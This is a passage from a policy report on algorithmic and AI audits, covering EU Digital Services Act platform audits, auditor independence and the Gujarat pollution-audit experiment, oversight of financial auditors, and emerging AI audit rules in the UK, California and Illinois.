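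Holznagel argues that auditors may use a platform's metrics but must interpret the law themselves, since Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the Act rather than with the platform's reading of it. The regulation's explanatory text supports Deloitte's interpretation, but Holznagel has the better argument about what readers need, since a platform can satisfy its own definition of "frequently" however lenient that definition is. The Commission could settle the matter by defining such terms itself.

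Publishing the benchmarks still has some value because outsiders can then argue about them. Holznagel learned from the audit, for example, that Facebook treats a decision on a user's complaint as timely if it comes within 72 hours.

The testing was also cautious. EY described checking that Facebook acknowledged reports of illegal content by inspecting a submission and confirming that the sender got a receipt. Holznagel suggests sending many such reports and measuring the response, as researchers did under an earlier German law.

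Reviews of risk assessments were similar. The regulation requires auditors to examine whether a platform's measures are effective, including by comparing risks before and after those measures. In its YouTube audit, EY inspected the system for scoring risks, but it is unclear from the report whether EY questioned the scores. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. They did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

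EY's report on YouTube contains a much broader exclusion. As Holznagel points out, EY declines on page 7 to give any opinion or assurance on how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. EY's checks of YouTube's recommendation system appear about 90 pages later, so a reader who turned straight to them could easily conclude that EY had given assurance on the algorithm. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar exclusions.

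FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was more willing to criticise. It applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions and reported the benchmark it used. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach, and FTI objected that X treated this only as a safeguard, without considering whether it could create risks. But Albert notes that even FTI's negative findings mostly concerned procedure.

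### Why auditors declined to conclude

Auditors gave two main reasons for reaching no conclusion. The more controversial was that the Commission was already investigating the platform. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on their main duties to assess and reduce risks to society. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, although it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. It explained that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen.

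The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to take this approach in many cases. Albert suggests that auditors also feared professional or legal challenges if the Commission later disagreed with them. Zornetta recounts one such disagreement, in which FTI found that X gave researchers the access to public data that the Act requires, while the Commission preliminarily found that it did not.

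But an auditor never sees all the evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip duties the Commission is investigating. An investigation is a reason to assume higher inherent risk and test more. The auditor could report what its own evidence supports and add that it has not seen the Commission's file. FTI reached conclusions about X despite an open investigation. BDO, which audited X in the second round, followed the industry guidance instead. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

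The other reason for disclaimers was missing evidence. Deloitte could not verify LinkedIn's transparency report because the company had no documented inventory of the processes and systems that produced it, and those processes and systems were too complex for Deloitte to design another check. By Zornetta's count, auditors reached no conclusion on 30 of Booking.com's duties and 18 of Zalando's for reasons unrelated to investigations. Disclaimers due to missing evidence are more informative because they show readers that a company cannot support its own claims.

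### Minors, recommendations and advertising

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled the same legal duties. EY did all of these audits except TikTok's, and its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical on these duties.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok (audited by KPMG) |
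|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on whether the settings worked throughout the year |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users gave; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Did not examine how TikTok determined age, because of a Commission investigation |
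| Do not target advertising using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made the advertiser responsible for its data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

Auditors checking the same duty could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the test they use. A 13-year-old who claims to be 20 would not count as a minor in the Facebook audit, but a good test of YouTube's age estimates might identify the same child as one. Similarly, a keyword filter can stop an advertiser from typing "diabetes" but not from targeting people who read about insulin.

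The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* describes the same problem in audits of platforms' duty to let influencers label paid content. Auditors found all eight platforms in its comparison compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors who admitted gaps in their evidence tended to reach less favourable conclusions than those who made confident but unsupported claims. Four reports are too few to establish this. The researchers also saw only the public versions, so the missing methods may be described in confidential annexes. Even if they are, the public cannot rely on methods that only the regulator can read.

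The researchers recommend adding tests with simulated users. To test how a platform treats minors, they would create accounts that differ only in age, some aged 14 to 17 and others 18 to 25. Each account would watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would count the advertisements that matched the account's interests. These counts would be much better evidence than a settings page. However, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults. With too few accounts, even a compliant platform would fail this test. An auditor should set the largest acceptable rate of matching advertisements in advance and use enough accounts to measure it.

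### Four levels for frontier developers

The EU requires the same level of assurance for every duty, from publishing a contact address to reducing risks to society. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Each level gives auditors more access than the one before.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
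| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; company statements; a few internal records | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across departments | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
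| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | The developer made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | The developer kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

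They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might include, for example, any company that came within three months of the state of the art during the past year. AAL-4 is for exceptional purposes, such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the developer's statements without checking them, and the researchers acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use, but still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor.

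In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

Nobody has shown how much more reliable an audit is at a higher level of assurance. One way to find out would be to plant known faults in a test model and its records, then compare how many the audit teams at each level find. Developers and auditors have also not agreed on how much a model can change before an audit conclusion lapses.

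A single number can also blur the difference between how broad a conclusion is and how confident the auditor is in it. An auditor at AAL-1 might be almost certain of a narrow fact, such as that two files are identical, while an auditor at AAL-3 might have doubts about a broad claim about a company's safety culture. Auditors should therefore report a level with each conclusion instead of using it to grade the company.

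### What an opinion should state

An announcement that a hiring tool "received a positive audit opinion" would leave an applicant to guess what the auditor had approved. A useful opinion would read more like this invented example:

> In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, the gap between men's and women's interview rates for nursing jobs was within five percentage points from January to June 2026. The employer chose the five-point limit. We treated errors that changed the gap by more than half a percentage point as material. We examined version 4.2 of the tool with a cut-off score of 70. We did not examine accuracy, other jobs, or differences by age, race or disability. The vendor withheld two of the nine bias tests we requested, so we give no opinion on its testing of updates. This opinion does not apply to later applicants or versions.

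Auditors should state these exclusions beside the conclusion, and a company that advertises the result should have to repeat them. An auditor who reaches no conclusion on a requirement should state in the opinion whether the cause was missing records, refused access, an investigation or the lack of a reliable test. A job applicant might reasonably worry about an employer that refused access but not about one whose auditor lacked a suitable test.

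Before publishing the report, a company may need to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It should mark each removal and give a general reason for it. It should never remove the criteria, the materiality threshold, the level of assurance or the list of what the auditor did not examine, because without them readers cannot tell how little a positive opinion may cover.

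## Independence from the audited company

An auditor who lists everything an opinion leaves out can still mislead readers if the audited company influenced what the opinion includes. Readers can seldom detect this influence from the report, so they need to know what ties the auditor has to the company.

### Six parts of independence

A company can influence its auditor in several ways. For the firm that audits the hiring tool, the main questions are these.

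- Ownership and fees: does the firm own shares in the employer or vendor, and how much of its income comes from them?
- Selection and dismissal: who picks the firm, and can the employer replace it after a bad report?
- Control of scope: who decides which jobs, versions and tests the audit covers?
- Self-review: will the firm judge work that it helped to design or carry out?
- Later employment: can the firm's staff take jobs with the employer or vendor soon after the audit?
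- Freedom to publish: can the firm release its findings, or correct the employer's account of them, without permission?

An auditor can be independent in one respect and not in another. The researchers who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics published their results in an academic paper, but Raji and colleagues point out that this "cooperative audit" let Pymetrics help frame the questions. A university might pay for a study of the hiring tool and choose every test, but sign a contract that lets the vendor block publication. Banning auditors from owning shares in the vendor would not prevent either problem.

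Raji and colleagues think that a third-party audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and what the auditor can access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

### Why payment might bias an audit

The usual argument against letting companies pay their auditors has five premises.

1. The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time.
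2. The company prefers a favourable report.
3. The auditor wants more work from this company or others like it.
4. Companies can tell which auditors are lenient.
5. The auditor can shade its findings with little risk of getting caught.

If all five are true, auditors' findings will on average be more favourable than the evidence warrants. This can happen without bribery, because strict auditors may lose clients to lenient ones, or an auditor who works closely with a client may come to see things the client's way.

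In almost every audit market, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market that worked differently.

Raji and colleagues review evidence for the third and fourth premises from other industries. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their vehicle. Private stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. Financial auditors also tended to do worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. But one study found that opportunities to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

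The second premise is sometimes false, because an employer that fears a lawsuit may want its auditor to find any bias before a court does, particularly if the report stays private. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what is being audited. Anyone with the hiring tool's records can show that an impact ratio is false, but an auditor who judges whether a platform has done enough about a risk can be generous to the platform without writing anything provably untrue.

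Paid auditors reported failures at most of the EU platforms they audited in 2025, so payment does not guarantee a favourable report. But nobody knows how many other failures those auditors excused. Measuring the bias requires comparing similar audits done under different incentives.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues made this comparison for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants that might pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

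The plants chose and paid their auditors. The average reported price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the economists randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes.

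- The research team assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

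Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. They placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

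Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The difference between the systems therefore could not be due to more honest firms joining the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

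The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution alone could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants strongly influenced the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

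The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to 1.5 times the limit.

### Why the changes may need one another

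The economists tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system.

Assigning auditors to companies and re-checking their audits could reinforce each other. Suppose an audit firm would lose a client worth $100,000 in future profit if it reported a failure. A regulator re-checks 20% of audits and catches every false report among them. If the firm cares only about money, the penalty must exceed $500,000 to deter a false report, because the firm would face it only one time in five. If the client can't choose its auditor, an honest report loses the firm no future business, so a much smaller penalty is enough, provided the client does not offer a bribe.

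Even a randomly assigned auditor may invent results if the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements. Raising the fee without re-checking the results may only increase the auditor's profit.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now selects the auditor so that neither regulators nor auditors can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules for environmental audits also use random selection and exclude auditors who have previously consulted for the project. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might collude with the auditors.

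### What carries over to AI audits

The incentives in Gujarat closely resemble those in New York, where an employer or vendor can choose a cheap and lenient firm to calculate its impact ratios. Re-checks should work well in New York, perhaps better than for pollution, because a second firm could recalculate a ratio from the same applicant records, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The vendor would only have to preserve the records and the version of the tool that the first firm examined.

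Other audit conclusions have no true value that someone can measure again. If one auditor decides that a platform has done enough to protect minors and another disagrees, the first may be too lenient or the second too strict. A bonus for agreement would reward auditors for correctly guessing what the second auditor will decide.

Tests for dangerous abilities are partly repeatable. Suppose one team gets a model to complete 12 of 100 dangerous tasks, and a second team gets it to complete 20. The first team may have hidden some results, or the second may be better at drawing out the model's abilities. To find out which, the second team can rerun the first team's exact tests on the same version of the model. If the model again completes about 12 tasks, the first team probably reported its results honestly but used weak tests.

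A regulator can also test an auditor on a case where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. For the hiring tool, the regulator could have two bias tests removed from the vendor's records and see whether the auditor notices. This would test the auditor only on the kinds of fault the regulator had thought of, and the vendor might warn the auditor.

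Random assignment is harder when audits are complicated. A Gujarat auditor needed about a day for each visit, and dozens of firms could do the work. An auditor of a frontier developer might spend weeks just learning how the company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need a long time to learn about a client.

More accurate audits may also change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant, but New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a more accurate report there would put less pressure on an employer to replace its tool.

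### X's change of auditor

According to Albert, FTI Consulting's 2024 audit of X was the only first-round EU platform audit to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the European Commission's open investigation, legal uncertainty and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

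X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

Albert infers that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. This is plausible because BDO belonged to the industry group that had recommended withholding judgement, but the timing of the change to BDO does not prove it on its own. Companies also change auditors because of price or to get a fresh view, and some other EU audit rules require periodic changes. X still received a negative overall opinion from BDO.

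FTI has apparently kept at least one client after a critical report. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives, and FTI rejected that reasoning.

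FTI was free to reach critical conclusions, and the law required X to publish them, but nothing stopped X from replacing FTI, whatever its motive. The public also lost a follow-up on the duties under investigation, because BDO did not conclude whether X had fixed the problems FTI found. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2025) has an appendix of documents attesting that the firm met the Act's conditions for auditors, including independence. An auditor can meet all of those conditions even if the company hired it to avoid a stricter auditor.

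Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor then gets to state whether the company's account is accurate. Under a similar EU rule, X could still have changed auditors, but it would have had to give its version of events publicly and let FTI respond.

### HireVue's account of its audit

When HireVue announced the results of ORCAA's audit in early 2021, its press release quoted the audit as concluding that HireVue's "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

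The audit behind this quotation was much narrower than the quotation implies. VentureBeat found that the eight-page report contained no analysis of training data or code. ORCAA had asked HireVue's staff, customers and test-takers what harm the software might cause. The questions concerned ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a legal agreement first.

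Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit to get good publicity. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied this and said he was proud of the outcome. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, suggested that complaints about how HireVue released the results were partly due to the lack of legal standards for audits. Parker also wanted a standard that defined what an algorithmic audit covers.

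Engler has the better argument. Even if HireVue quoted the report word for word, most readers of the press release would assume ORCAA had tested the software's decisions for bias, and few would sign a legal agreement to learn that it hadn't.

Raji and colleagues trace the problem to HireVue's control over the scope of ORCAA's audit and over public communication about it, so paying ORCAA from a public fund would not have prevented it. An audit contract should let the auditor publish a summary that anyone can read, and publicly correct the client if the client misdescribes the findings. The client could still ask the auditor to remove trade secrets or fix factual errors before publication.

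### What the laws require

The EU, New York City and California have each written rules on auditors' independence. Illinois's annual audits of large frontier developers, required from 2028, will also depend on a definition of independence. California's law, AB 1405, will apply from 2029 to audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains its text.

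| Question | EU Digital Services Act | New York City | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can auditors review their own work? | No, if they provided related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit | No, if they were ever involved in using, developing or distributing the tool | No, if they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated what they would audit |
| Can former employees of the company take part? | No specific waiting period | Yes, if the employment has ended and they were not involved with the tool | Only after 12 months, if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or materially took part in it |
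| Can auditors work for the company afterwards? | They can't provide related non-audit services for 12 months | Yes | Yes, but individuals can't seek or accept a job there during the audit |
| What limits apply to fees and financial interests? | The fee can't depend on the result | No direct or material indirect financial interest in the employer or vendor during the audit | No interest likely to impair independence; reasonable pay is allowed |
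| How long can the same firm stay? | Ten years in a row | No limit | No limit |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The platform | The employer or vendor, in practice | The law does not specify |
| Who pays? | The platform | The employer or vendor, in practice | The law does not specify |

California's 12-month rule applies to individuals, not to the whole firm. An audit firm could hire the vendor's head of testing in January and audit the vendor in June, as long as that person did not work on the audit. The rule also would not exclude someone who had worked for the vendor on an unrelated product, unless another interest or relationship made a conflict likely.

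An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped this restriction, so auditors can take a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. New York also allows this. The EU restricts later consulting work by the audit firm but sets no specific waiting period for the firm's employees who want to join the platform.

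California exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards. Two firms doing the same AI audit could therefore follow different rules.

All three laws in the table let the companies that need a favourable result choose their own auditor. None of them requires a company to explain why it replaced an auditor, sets a minimum audit fee, or limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. A company could comply with all three and still offer next year's contract to the most lenient bidder.

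These laws also do not give auditors the right to publish their results. In the EU and New York, the audited company publishes them. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a report but does not require anyone to publish it.

### Who should choose and pay

A regulator could assign auditors, as in Gujarat. For hiring tools, this would remove auditors' incentive to be lenient without requiring much new expertise, because many firms can calculate selection rates. The regulator would have to check for conflicts of interest first and let an employer object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as earlier work for a competitor.

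Pooling fees would end direct payments from vendors to their auditors. Suppose 200 vendors each paid $30,000 a year into a shared fund, for a total of $6 million. The fund could pay $27,000 for each vendor's audit and $15,000 for each of 40 re-checks. A vendor would pay the same amount whatever its auditor found. Pooling would achieve little if vendors could still choose their auditors, because a lenient firm would still attract the most work.

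Rotating auditors is a weaker remedy. There is fairly good evidence that auditors are more lenient towards companies they know. In nearly 17,000 audits, which Raji and colleagues cite, inspectors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. But new auditors have to learn how a company works, and studies of rotation in financial auditing have mixed results. Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant and still produced mostly unreliable reports, since the plant could choose another lenient firm. Frequent rotation would also give a company an excuse to remove a critical auditor.

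Public auditors do not depend on fees from the companies they examine, but they may lack money or skill, or face political pressure. Gujarat turned to private auditors because its court believed government inspections had failed. New York's consumer protection department was not working for the employers whose published audits it reviewed, but it missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff later found.

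Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits of frontier developers. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or vice versa. The researchers also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

A serious objection to strict independence rules is that few people can audit a frontier model well, and many of them learned how at a developer. Suppose ten people can run a difficult test of a model's dangerous abilities, and eight of them used to work for its developer. A ban on all former employees would leave two. If three of the eight left within the past year after working on the tests under audit, a rule like California's would exclude only those three, leaving seven.

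The objection justifies a narrow rule on past employment, but not letting auditors judge their own work or keep shares in the developer. An engineer who left the developer two years ago would satisfy California's 12-month rule, but she would gain from a favourable audit if she still held valuable shares. She should have to sell them or stay off the audit. If a firm lacks enough eligible experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest that it subcontract or join a consortium.

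The shortage also does not justify letting developers choose their auditors, because a regulator can choose from the same small group. With only three or four eligible firms, a lottery would offer little protection against a developer that had courted all of them. A regulator could instead appoint one firm for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it without the regulator's approval. The auditor would have time to learn how the company works and would not have to please the company to keep the job. Each year, a second firm could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

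## Who qualifies and supervises auditors

To appoint an audit firm for three years, a regulator must be able to tell which firms are competent, and someone must then check the firm's work. New York's hiring law does little to ensure either. It requires auditors to be independent of the employer and the vendor but doesn't require any qualifications, and the city's own review of published audits missed most of the potential violations in them.

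### Four ways to control quality

Governments and professions control the quality of auditors in four main ways. Registration requires auditors to give an authority their names and other details before they can sell audits. A professional licence allows a person to practise after passing exams and gaining experience. Accreditation applies to a whole firm, which an authority assesses and formally recognises as competent and impartial. In an inspection, a supervisor reopens finished audits to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

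| Control | What someone checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The auditor's identity and declarations | An incompetent auditor can fill in the form correctly |
| Professional licence | One person's knowledge, experience and conduct | A qualified person can be careless, or take on work that the exam didn't cover |
| Accreditation | A firm's procedures and staff, and a few of its audits as they happen | The firm can work carefully when an assessor is present and cut corners elsewhere |
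| Inspection | The evidence behind finished audits | People may rely on a bad audit for months before an inspector opens it, if one ever does |

In an earlier example, the hiring tool's result depended on 100 women who abandoned the questionnaire. Suppose the criteria tell the auditor to count every applicant, but the auditor leaves these women out. The gap falls from 5.7 points to 3, and the tool passes. Registration would not prevent this. A licensed statistician could make the same mistake, though she might lose her licence if someone reported it. An accreditor might notice that the firm never compares its data with the employer's list of applicants. An inspector who made that comparison would find 2,000 applicants on the list and only 1,900 in the calculation.

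Inspectors usually have time to reopen only a sample of a firm's audits. If a firm does 200 hiring audits a year and ten are faulty, inspectors who reopen ten at random have about a 41% chance of finding at least one faulty audit. There are so few frontier developers that inspectors could reopen every audit of them.

The controls also depend on one another. Inspectors need a register to know whom to inspect, and their findings matter more if the auditor has a licence or accreditation to lose.

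### What changed in US financial auditing in 2002

American accountants used to largely supervise themselves. States licensed individual accountants, but the profession's own institute wrote the auditing standards, and large firms periodically reviewed one another's quality controls. Around the start of 2002, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review. Andersen's client Enron, an energy company, had collapsed in an accounting scandal a few weeks earlier, but the review did not cover that audit. Licensing, professional standards and peer review had not prevented the audit's failure.

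Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms must register with the board to audit public companies. The board writes the standards for those audits and can fine or bar firms. It annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the rest at least every three years. Public companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so it does not rely on voluntary funding from the auditors it inspects.

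The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, but it also limited the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients and made executives vouch for their accounts. Comparing audits before and after the act therefore can't isolate the effect of inspection. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors all had to register with the board, but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. The auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

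This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection improves audits, although the countries that admitted inspectors may have differed from the others in ways that also affected auditors. Auditors can also issue more warnings without those warnings being more accurate.

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), and that these firms had tended to do worse work than those that stayed.

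The board's reports were less useful to the companies that choose auditors. Lennox and Pittman (2010) concluded in *Auditing the auditors* that these companies did not treat the reports as a signal of quality. The reports gave no overall grade, and the law kept criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixed the problems within a year.

Inspection has not made poor audits rare either. The board reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A client's accounts can be right even if the auditor gathered too little evidence.

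Auditors can prepare for an inspection much as vendors prepare for a test. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and reworked some of the files. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Inspectors may also find problems well before anyone stops the auditor. BF Borgers was registered, and the board had already inspected it, when the commission barred it in 2024 for failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings.

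In 2003 the accounting board temporarily adopted the profession's existing standards, so its inspectors could begin by checking whether auditors had followed them. AI auditors have no common standards that an inspecting board could adopt in the same way. An inspector could still detect practices that would be wrong under any method, such as reporting tests that were never run, giving totals that don't match the records, or drawing a conclusion about the whole tool from one occupation.

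### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

Accreditation is further along, but only for audits of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind.

Under the general standard, a certification body must show that its auditors are competent and justify the time it allows for each audit. Someone who did not take part in the audit must decide whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including knowledge of AI systems and their risks. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, can assess the certification body by examining its files and watching some of its auditors at work.

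If an accredited body has certified the hiring tool's vendor, the accreditor has checked that the body can audit a management system, and the body has checked that the vendor runs one. Neither has to test the tool, so accreditation makes the certificate better evidence that the vendor follows its procedures, but not evidence about the gap between men and women in the tool's results.

ISO/IEC 42006 therefore doesn't qualify a firm to measure a tool's outputs. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is a closer fit for that work. It calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of others where they can. In a typical comparison, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and checks which get the right answer. An accreditor could do the same with audit firms by giving each a hiring tool with a known gap of 11 points. This would be harder to arrange for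 dangerous abilities in a frontier model, because nobody knows the right answer unless someone has planted the ability.

### The UK's choice of where to start

The UK government considered several of these controls two months after ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms are a fairly small part of this market, which the department expects to grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI.

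The department considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes auditors use, and accrediting audit firms. It preferred to begin with professionals because standards for AI assurance were still immature. A certified process could soon be out of date, and an accreditor would have had little to assess most firms against. The department planned a consortium that would draw up a voluntary code of ethics, then a framework of the skills auditors need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

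The government's reasons are sound but incomplete. A code of ethics and a list of skills can be useful even while test methods keep changing. But Arthur Andersen's staff also had professional licences, which didn't prevent the firm's audit failures, and the government's plan included nobody to re-examine finished audits. The objection to accreditation is also weaker for management-system audits, since accreditors could already use ISO/IEC 42006.

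Another problem with a licensing exam is that it could test candidates only on existing methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An exam could test whether candidates know the weaknesses of existing methods, but passing it would not enable them to avoid every one.

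Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026. The roadmap also has no legal force, and under a voluntary scheme a firm with no certified staff could still sell audits.

### Illinois: compulsory audits under borrowed standards

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of frontier developers. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in May 2026, by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, and the governor signed it in July. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

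The audit requirement covers frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the act and the internal controls that support it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

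The auditor's checks therefore depend on the act's other duties, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework covers how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and other attacks, governs itself, uses outside evaluators and handles the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish a report before it releases a new or substantially changed model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

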